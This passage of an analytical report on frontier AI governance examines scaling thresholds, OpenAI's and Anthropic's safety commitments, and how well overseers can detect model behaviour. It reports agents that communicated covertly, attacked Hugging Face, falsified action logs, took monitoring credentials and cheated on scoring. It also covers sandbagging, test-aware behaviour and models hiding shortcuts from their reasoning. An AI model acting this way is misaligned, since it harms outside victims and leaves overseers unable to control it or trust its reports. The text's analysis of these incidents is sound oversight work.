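The formula also assumes that the developer can tell how far a model is from the threshold. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its log of changes to the policy that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it could not confidently predict buffers with its techniques. It dropped the number in October 2024 and now relies on informal estimates. The company thought this posed little risk at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

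### Who foresaw what

The thresholds themselves began as educated guesses. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, noted that companies had published theirs with little explanation of how they chose them. He defended the haste, since the companies were not waiting for a consensus before building larger models either. He then proposed six thresholds of his own:

- advising a non-expert on making a chemical or biological weapon
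- helping a moderately resourced state to make far more damaging ones
- making professional persuasion much more cost-effective
- greatly improving such a state's hacking operations
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws
- automating or greatly speeding up AI research.

A capability qualified only if it had a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion, even after society had reacted to the first incidents. Fraud, for example, might not qualify, because banks would probably improve their defences before the losses became enormous. This test is close to Wildavsky's advice to rely on resilience for most harms and guard in advance against the worst.

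So far the guesses have been fairly good. OpenAI was already tracking hacking in December 2023, more than two and a half years before it found a model at its highest threshold. But companies have also removed dangers from their lists at unfortunate moments. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that in February 2026 Anthropic deleted its references to cyber operations, which it had been assessing but had never set a formal threshold for. Less than six months later, OpenAI could no longer rule out that a model had reached its most serious category for hacking.

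Lists can also omit dangers that nobody knows how to measure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets full thresholds only for capabilities that the company can test for. OpenAI therefore left "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without direction, in a lesser category for further research. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 reportedly worked by themselves for days.

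### From company promise to law

The idea spread quickly. OpenAI published its framework within three months of Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024, although it initially planned to choose the safeguards for each threshold case by case. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies pledged to establish similar frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Companies also borrowed details from each other. OpenAI's 2025 version, for example, adopted a pair of internal reports on capabilities and safeguards that parallel Anthropic's.

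Governments then made some of this compulsory. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act all call for frontier developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Companies have responded by writing separate documents. OpenAI (2026) says its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers specific legal obligations, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them.

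A law can require a company to publish a framework without requiring it to stop at a particular capability. Anthropic was already publishing a compliance document for these laws in February 2026, and could still withdraw its best-known promise.

### What Anthropic learned from its thresholds

Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into levels, loosely modelled on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It described the second and third levels in detail and left the higher ones largely undefined, because the company expected to know more by the time it needed them.

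The third level is the best evidence that the approach can work. It mainly concerns people with modest resources who want chemical or biological weapons. To meet the level's requirements, Anthropic built classifiers, which are separate systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and it activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Reviewing the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) reports that the commitment pushed staff to develop stronger safeguards, and that the company could put them in place without help from other companies.

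According to the same account, the thresholds were far more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected, and the company often could not tell whether a model had passed one or only come close. In biology, its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

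When Anthropic was unsure whether a threshold had been crossed, it added the safeguards anyway, which is how a buffer should work. But it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade governments and other companies to act. This part of its plan mostly failed. The evidence of a crossing was too uncertain to make a strong case, and Anthropic found that governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety.

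The threshold for automated AI research proved especially hard to define, as the policy's changelog shows.

| Date | Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Added for models that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Split into two: doing all the work of an entry-level researcher, and dramatically speeding up progress |
| February 2026 | Merged into one: fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into a single year |
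| April 2026 | Clarified to mean faster progress in AI itself, not more productive researchers |
| July 2026 | Not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be much slower without AI tools |

One of these changes was awkwardly timed, because Anthropic removed a threshold two weeks after saying it was becoming harder to show that a model had not reached it. On 10 February 2026, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level-researcher threshold, but said this judgement required more subjective assessments than it would like. Reaching the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a documented case that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing goals of their own, and the change removed this obligation too. However, Anthropic had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by every clearly more capable model, so it did not stop analysing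 the danger.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in the prospectus for its share sale that it had met its research threshold. It based this statement, which Zinner quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed in current ones. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

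Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Declaring a threshold met because of what is coming also fits the idea of a buffer. But if METR's suspicion is right, the warning should have come months earlier.

### The promise to pause

Until 2026, including in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that wording. Karnofsky, who in 2024 had presented delay as part of if-then commitments, led the rewrite.

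Anthropic gives two main reasons. The first is that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace of development and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The second is that one company may be unable to achieve the highest levels of protection alone. Anthropic cites a report from the research organisation RAND, which rated security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and much of the stronger protection has moved to the recommendations.

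The promise had never been unconditional. Williams and Freund, who work at the research centre GovAI, trace an escape clause back to the first version. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, also let it do so if any developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, which is a fairly ordinary situation in a competitive industry.

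Anthropic also acknowledged that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold reached, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A simple model shows how this problem combines with ambiguous tests. Suppose a pause costs C, continuing with a model that has crossed the threshold would cost the company L, and the probability that the model has crossed is p. A company that considers only its own interests declares the threshold reached if

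p > C/L.

If pausing costs the company 10 (C) and it would lose 20 (L) by not pausing when the danger is real, it waits until it is more than 50% sure of the danger. If the damage to everyone would be 200, society would want a pause at any probability above 5%. If rivals catch up and the cost of pausing rises to 16, the company waits until it is 80% sure, and the tests may never make it that sure.

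Version 3.0 reduces C because declaring that a threshold has been reached no longer implies a pause. This should make the company more willing to declare one. Its November announcement, which was based only on expectation, fits that prediction, although a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose such information. The disadvantage is that a declaration now has weaker consequences.

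Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new version at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and a report that admits high risk while justifying deployment will not cause the same alarm. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

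On the other side, they note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and now publishes a risk report every three to six months, which can cover models it uses only internally. They also think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep, and they had already doubted that it would ever pause. This is a reasonable defence of the revision, but if well-informed observers did not expect the company to honour the delay, the original commitment gave less protection than it appeared to.

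The goals that replaced some of the old requirements are not binding, but Anthropic says it has met at least one of them early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. By its own assessment, Anthropic completed this in October 2026.

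Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July. The changes include a clearer statement that the company may pause whenever it thinks appropriate, and a power for the trust that oversees the company to request an outside review of any risk report.

### OpenAI reaches "Critical"

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model rated High could significantly increase an existing danger, and needs safeguards before release. A model rated Critical could create a new kind of danger, and needs safeguards during development as well.

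In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. If a model is Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. No such standard existed in April 2025, when OpenAI published this version. AI Lab Watch complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not stated how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, and that the document was therefore not much of a commitment.

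In February 2026, before any model had come near Critical, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had failed to apply required protections against misbehaviour by GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for hacking. OpenAI replied that the protections were required only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The framework mentions that condition where it describes the risk, but not where it lists the safeguards, so each side could cite part of the text to support its reading.

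After the attack on Hugging Face in July, several experts argued that the models responsible had crossed the Critical threshold. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*, quotes Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, who thought a plain reading supported this. But he also thought it was debatable, because "all severity levels" might require the most serious kind of flaw, one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about whether the models were Critical.

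OpenAI's next announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), concerned Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the attack. The company said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed Astra's Critical rating. Astra had broken out of a hardened web browser to run commands on the computer, and had combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. That is close to the evidence Johnson thought the threshold might require. OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so it had not given that rating to the models that attacked Hugging Face.

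It released Astra on 3 September, 28 days after it first concluded that it could not rule out the threshold.

| The framework's text from 2025 | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | It announced a rewrite on 18 August, 12 days after it could no longer rule out Critical |
| It will halt further development until it has specified safeguards for Critical models | It paused the work that missed its new requirements, continued some smaller-scale work, and restarted a large training run for future versions on 28 August |
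| Critical models need safeguards during development | It isolated test environments and monitored all of Astra's work with tools |
| Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before release | It judged that they did on 1 September and released the model two days later |

### Two readings of the 28 days

On one reading, the commitment worked. OpenAI had been tracking this danger since 2023, so it had a plan when a model became capable enough. It acted before it was certain and told the public within a day. The framework asks for a halt only until suitable safeguards exist and sets no minimum length, so a short halt is not in itself a breach. OpenAI also reported that the safeguards brought great costs and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

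Astra also behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in most of the company's tests. In a simulation with the safeguards off, Sol tried in 56% of runs to break into surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, although it was also less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning.

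On the other reading, crossing the threshold had become a step in launching a model. OpenAI restricted development but did not stop it entirely, and the two-week training pause it announced in August was a response to the Hugging Face attack more than to the Critical rating. The company rated the model Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same post, when release was days away. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or reached the highest thresholds, which is late to decide what those thresholds require.

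The safeguards were good but far from complete. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak attempts seeking help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. About one request in 12 to Astra still succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries (1 − 0.915⁸). The real chance of a damaging attack is lower, because OpenAI also monitors suspicious accounts and initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

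The order of events matters more than the number of days. OpenAI had not specified a Critical standard beforehand, so it decided what such a model needed while preparing that model for release. Outsiders could see that it had added serious safeguards, but they could not check them against a standard written before there was a product waiting for release. The threshold did change what OpenAI did, as the first reading says, but this does not establish that it would have stopped a release if the safeguards had taken a year. OpenAI's decision later in September to delay GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the company will sometimes hold a model back, though the reason in that case was the model's behaviour, not its hacking ability.

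### When rivals do not match the promise

Both companies have tried to plan for competitors that ignore the rules. Their clauses work differently.

| Policy | When the clause applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency involving a reckless actor | It might loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | It might lower its own safeguards, and would press the US government to act |
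| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | It could lower its own if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but would have to say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, 2026 | It clearly leads, or all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures | It will delay its most capable models until it can make a strong safety case or match those competitors |

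OpenAI's clause has sensible limits, but they depend on OpenAI's own judgement of the overall risk. If several companies each lower their safeguards slightly, staying just above the least careful company, each can believe it has added little risk while the general standard falls.

Anthropic's current version takes the opposite approach. Anthropic promises to delay when nobody is close behind or when everyone else is being careful too, the two situations in which delay would hurt it least. Neither promise applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is when a binding commitment would be most useful. Anthropic considers such a race likely enough to prepare for.

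Competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The rapid spread of frameworks in 2023 and 2024 partly supports his account. But a practice that helps with recruitment is easier to copy than a delay that makes a company lose its lead, and Amodei now also wants legislation to slow frontier development.

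According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Nine months earlier, it had withdrawn its promise to pause, so a company may pause without having promised to. A voluntary pause on releases can protect the public as well as a promised one while it lasts, but rivals and regulators cannot plan around this one because Anthropic alone decides when it ends.

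## Can overseers see what they need to see?

An if-then commitment is hard to apply when a company cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic often could not tell. Releasing models in steps helps only if failures come to light, and OpenAI's tests missed failures that appeared when its staff began using a model. Both are problems of observability, meaning whether the people who must respond to a problem can detect it. Overseers have four things to watch, and seeing one clearly tells them little about the others. The delays below are rough estimates.

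| What to watch | Who sees it first | Usual delay | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | The developer, and any outside testers it admits | Days to months after training | Weak prompts, small budgets, tests nobody has invented yet, deliberate underperformance |
| How it behaves in use | The developer's monitors, then users | Minutes if a monitor flags it, otherwise weeks | The volume of activity, and reasoning the model does not write down |
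| What happens inside companies | Staff | Weeks for managers, longer for the public | Confidentiality, and staff who do not pass on what they saw |
| Slow effects on society | Statistical agencies and researchers | Years | Other changes at the same time |

### What a test can establish

A model may do better with different prompts or tools, so its score on a test of ability is usually a lower bound on what it can do. A commitment triggered by a high score may therefore take effect too late.

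Sometimes the right test does not exist yet. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at controlling what appears in its written reasoning than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because researchers had not yet built the benchmark that measures this ability. The ability matters because people often read a model's reasoning to check what the model is doing.

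Testing AI agents individually can also understate what they can do as a group. In July 2026 OpenAI ran thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. It meant to keep each one isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that together they reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

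Scores can also be too high if the model cheats. The agents on ExploitGym worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without hacking anything, and OpenAI's scoring would have accepted it. Evaluators can look for cheating, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken into in the way the test demands, so an honest model could score at most 60–70%. If a company set its threshold at 80%, an honest model would never reach it.

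Deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", is harder to rule out. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises AISI's findings from December 2025. Some models could sandbag when researchers prompted them to, but AISI had no evidence of any doing so spontaneously. This is mildly reassuring, but the evidence is a year old, and a model that sandbags successfully looks the same as one that lacks the ability.

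Tests of behaviour have a further weakness, because a model may act differently if it can tell that it is in a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction u of real tasks, recognises a fraction a of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. Testers will then observe misbehaviour at a rate of

t = (1 − a) × u.

If the model recognises 90% of tests, the real rate is ten times the observed one. The same problem affects the 3/n rule used earlier for Utah's prescriptions. After 3,000 tests without misbehaviour, the upper bound seems to be 0.1%. But if the model recognised 90% of them, only 300 tests were informative, and the bound is 1%. The testers do not know what share of the tests the model recognised, so they cannot tell which bound applies.

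Models reason about how people will judge them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many ExploitGym agents already had the right answer but went on for days trying to satisfy a second check, which OpenAI had never implemented. AISI had an incident of its own, in which agents in a hacking test acted against real people. When AISI replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often and more often remarked that they were in a test (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). The newer models may be better behaved, better at spotting tests, or both. OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations should make tests harder to spot, but a test that asks a model to break into a computer is harder to disguise.

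### When the indicator improves and the behaviour does not

Once people are using a model, overseers depend on monitoring. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents. All three become harder if the model leaves less evidence of what it is doing. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how far people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

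A model's written reasoning is especially useful evidence because it can reveal a plan before the model acts on it. In the ExploitGym runs, agents wrote that attacking an outside company was probably beyond their task, and then joined the attack. METR found that at least a fifth of the agents were interested in tampering with the records of their actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries, all of them small experiments. But the agents did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning, which is largely why investigators could reconstruct their motives.

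Overseers cannot count on future models being as easy to monitor as today's. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), AISI's report of 2 December, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Under adaptive governance, a regulator who can monitor models well enough today may not be able to when the next review is due.

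Developers can also damage the evidence by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty to the model's written reasoning. The penalty was for taking shortcuts, which means getting a high score without really doing the task. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

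Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, adds that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run. If shortcuts themselves rose by as much, every 1,000 at the start became 1,260 by the end, and the silent ones rose from 112 to about 459. Anyone who tracked only the vocabulary of the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had more than halved, when it had grown and a much larger share of it did not show in the reasoning.

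This was a small run and not part of any released model. Google also did a similar run without the penalty, and that model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause. The model had learned to stop mentioning shortcuts, which the penalty rewarded.

Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Regulators could make the same mistake with companies if they judged developers by how rarely their monitors reported misbehaviour, which would give developers a reason to use weaker monitors.

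### Sixty-eight days inside OpenAI

The ExploitGym runs ended in the attack on Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so neither public use nor a law that takes effect at release would have exposed its faults. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says more generally that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that several practices for overseeing frontier models have fallen behind.

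METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' main message board between 8 and 13 July and estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Agents had been using improvised boards since May. METR did not examine how OpenAI detected them, so the dates below come from OpenAI's own account and from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What there was to see | What OpenAI's staff did |
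|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file | Nothing on record |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know of the board |
| 27 June | A security alert, which staff trace to agents using the board | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
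| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage | Staff repair the service, which also wipes the board, and resume testing |
| 8 July | Agents build a new board, and within days attack Hugging Face | Nothing on record |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity | Staff investigate and link it to Hugging Face the next day |

The alert that exposed the whole affair came 68 days after the first note. One team saw part of the agents' communication within about two weeks, but what each group saw did not reach the people who could have put it together. An outage finally prompted a serious investigation, but even then the investigators missed what the board meant.

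Hugging Face noticed sooner. It cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI realised this only when it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials. If the victim had been a company with weaker security, the attack might have lasted longer.

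Real alerts are hard to recognise when most alerts are false, so the decision on 27 June may have been less careless than it looks now. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 agent runs go seriously wrong, and that a monitor flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. Staff then receive nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Only one alert in 112 is real, so staff may be unable to recognise a failure even though the monitor flagged it. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of real alerts to about one in 12, and a small team could take those alerts seriously.

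Much of the evidence was also in OpenAI's records. After the attack, the company used hindsight to improve its monitors and ran them over an earlier training run that had contributed to the model. The results showed unauthorised communication and complex cheating becoming more common as training went on. Collecting more data would not have revealed this earlier unless someone had known what to look for.

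The agents could have made detection harder still. They gained access to stored credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, according to Axios. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes the lesson that the controls that prevent, detect and limit an attack must be independent, so that defeating one does not defeat the rest.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems in tests before release. AISI, which exists to test such models, paused its riskiest hacking evaluations after its own incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring of the tests among the changes AISI made before resuming.

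### Reporting duties and resident evaluators

Soon after the attack, a former OpenAI board member called for more visibility into how AI companies use their own AI internally, beyond the testing they do before a release (Fortune, 2026). Companies can provide this visibility mainly by reporting what they find or by letting outsiders in to look.

Some reporting is already mandatory. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. These deadlines start only when the company knows of the incident. OpenAI took 68 days to understand what its agents were doing and two more to announce its involvement, so a reporting deadline would have applied only to those last two days.

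Deadlines are more useful when a company knows about an incident and keeps quiet. OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki earlier in 2026 and used it as a message board. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company stayed silent for weeks and confirmed the incident only after Reuters wrote about it. SB 53 might not have covered this case. Its definition of an incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, although it also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The wiki takeover was arguably too minor to qualify, even though it was an early example of the behaviour behind a much more serious attack. A law meant to give early warning would need to cover near misses as well.

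SB 53 also requires large developers to send California regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Overseers need to know about internal use, but the summaries cover only the risks that the company thought to assess. Officials can demand more information after an incident. In August, for example, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident.

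Embedded evaluators could see problems before there is anything to report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

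The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's position, because the law requires banks to admit their examiners, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how a company can limit investigators who depend on an invitation. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact anything not already public. They could study what the agents did and why, but the agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern and how well the safeguards worked. The Decoder reported that METR had argued for broader investigations that would trace the causes, which it expected to take weeks or months.

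METR acknowledged the pressure this creates. It said that while drafting and editing its report, it had considered whether the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its conclusions. It also praised OpenAI for sharing more data each time the investigators asked, and said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report noted. A government inspector with a right of entry would have less reason to worry about the next invitation, but might not have been ready to start within two weeks of the attack becoming public.

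Access does not solve the problem of volume either. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that its agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and it could not rule out that its own agents had misled it. Six evaluators at Anthropic will probably face the same difficulty every day. They may still be valuable because worried employees can take concerns to them. In late May, for example, one OpenAI team had seen enough to interest an outsider.

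### Good data and a disputed cause

Overseers often have excellent data on slow effects on society but still can't agree on what it means. Perhaps the best example is whether young people are losing jobs to AI. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and governments have measured employment carefully ever since.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI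 is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

These findings are compatible, because they come from different countries and measure different things, and a company can hire fewer beginners for years before its total staff shrinks. But they don't establish the cause. Suppose youth hiring falls by 20% in jobs exposed to AI and by 14% in the rest. Something other than AI evidently reduced hiring everywhere, so researchers subtract the second figure from the first, which leaves six percentage points. That difference is AI's effect only if nothing else reduced hiring more in the exposed jobs. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and technology companies, which employ many people in exposed jobs, were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

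More years of data will help less than one might hope. The method needs a comparison group of workers whom AI has hardly affected, and that group shrinks as more employers adopt AI. AI may also affect this group indirectly, for instance if young people who cannot find programming work compete for jobs in shops. AI's effect could therefore become harder to isolate as it grows.

A legislature that plans to act once the evidence is clear may therefore wait a very long time. It could instead decide in advance how it would respond to particular figures. Help for unemployed young people is worth giving whether they lost their jobs because of AI or high interest rates, so a government could tie it to the hiring figures alone. But a tax on replacing workers with AI would do little good if interest rates were to blame, so the hiring figures alone wouldn't justify it.

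## How much time passes between a warning and serious harm?

Seeing a danger early helps only if there is still time to respond. For the misuse of AI, the warning time is the sum of three periods. The first runs from an early sign of a dangerous ability in one model to a later model that has the ability in full. The second lasts until the ability has spread from its first developer to many other people, and the third lasts until someone uses it to do serious harm.

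Some dangers skip the stage in which an ability spreads. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, did damage while they were still held by the company that had built them. But most misuse passes through all three stages, and hacking is probably the ability with the best evidence on each.

### From an early sign to a dangerous ability

AISI tests models' hacking skills on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model must break into unaided. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's model was the first to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was an easy target because AISI had planted a way in, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for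 setting off alarms.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive research and has no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run, 11 by GPT-6 Astra and 12 by GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). AISI had spent five months on the range, and its chief executive had expected it "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

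The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security team to respond to an intrusion, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials. Zorz adds that a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. A member of the public using Astra with its safeguards on would find a real company much harder to attack. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models can probably do more than this range required.

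The result is better evidence of how quickly models improve than of danger to any particular company. OpenAI released Sol, which always failed, in July and GPT-6 Astra, which always succeeded, about two months later, on 3 September. Only five months passed between the first success on the easy network and a model that could beat the hard one, and AISI needed that long just to build the harder test.

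A pass-or-fail test gives little warning before a model first passes it, but partial scores give more. On The Last Ones, a multi-step test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview, two months newer, averaged 22 and sometimes finished. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes several tiers of challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any in the "elite" tier. The elite challenges can still give a warning, because no model has yet solved one.

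Trends can also provide notice, if they hold. AISI estimates models' time horizon for hacking, meaning the length of task they can complete reliably. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows k-fold in

d × log₂ k months.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks AI models can handle at eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. An official preparing for models that could handle tasks eight times as long would have expected them in 24 months on the earlier estimate and 14 on the later one. The revision, made after only three months, cut the expected preparation time by ten months. Mythos Preview and another new model then exceeded even the faster trend.

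### When will AI do AI research?

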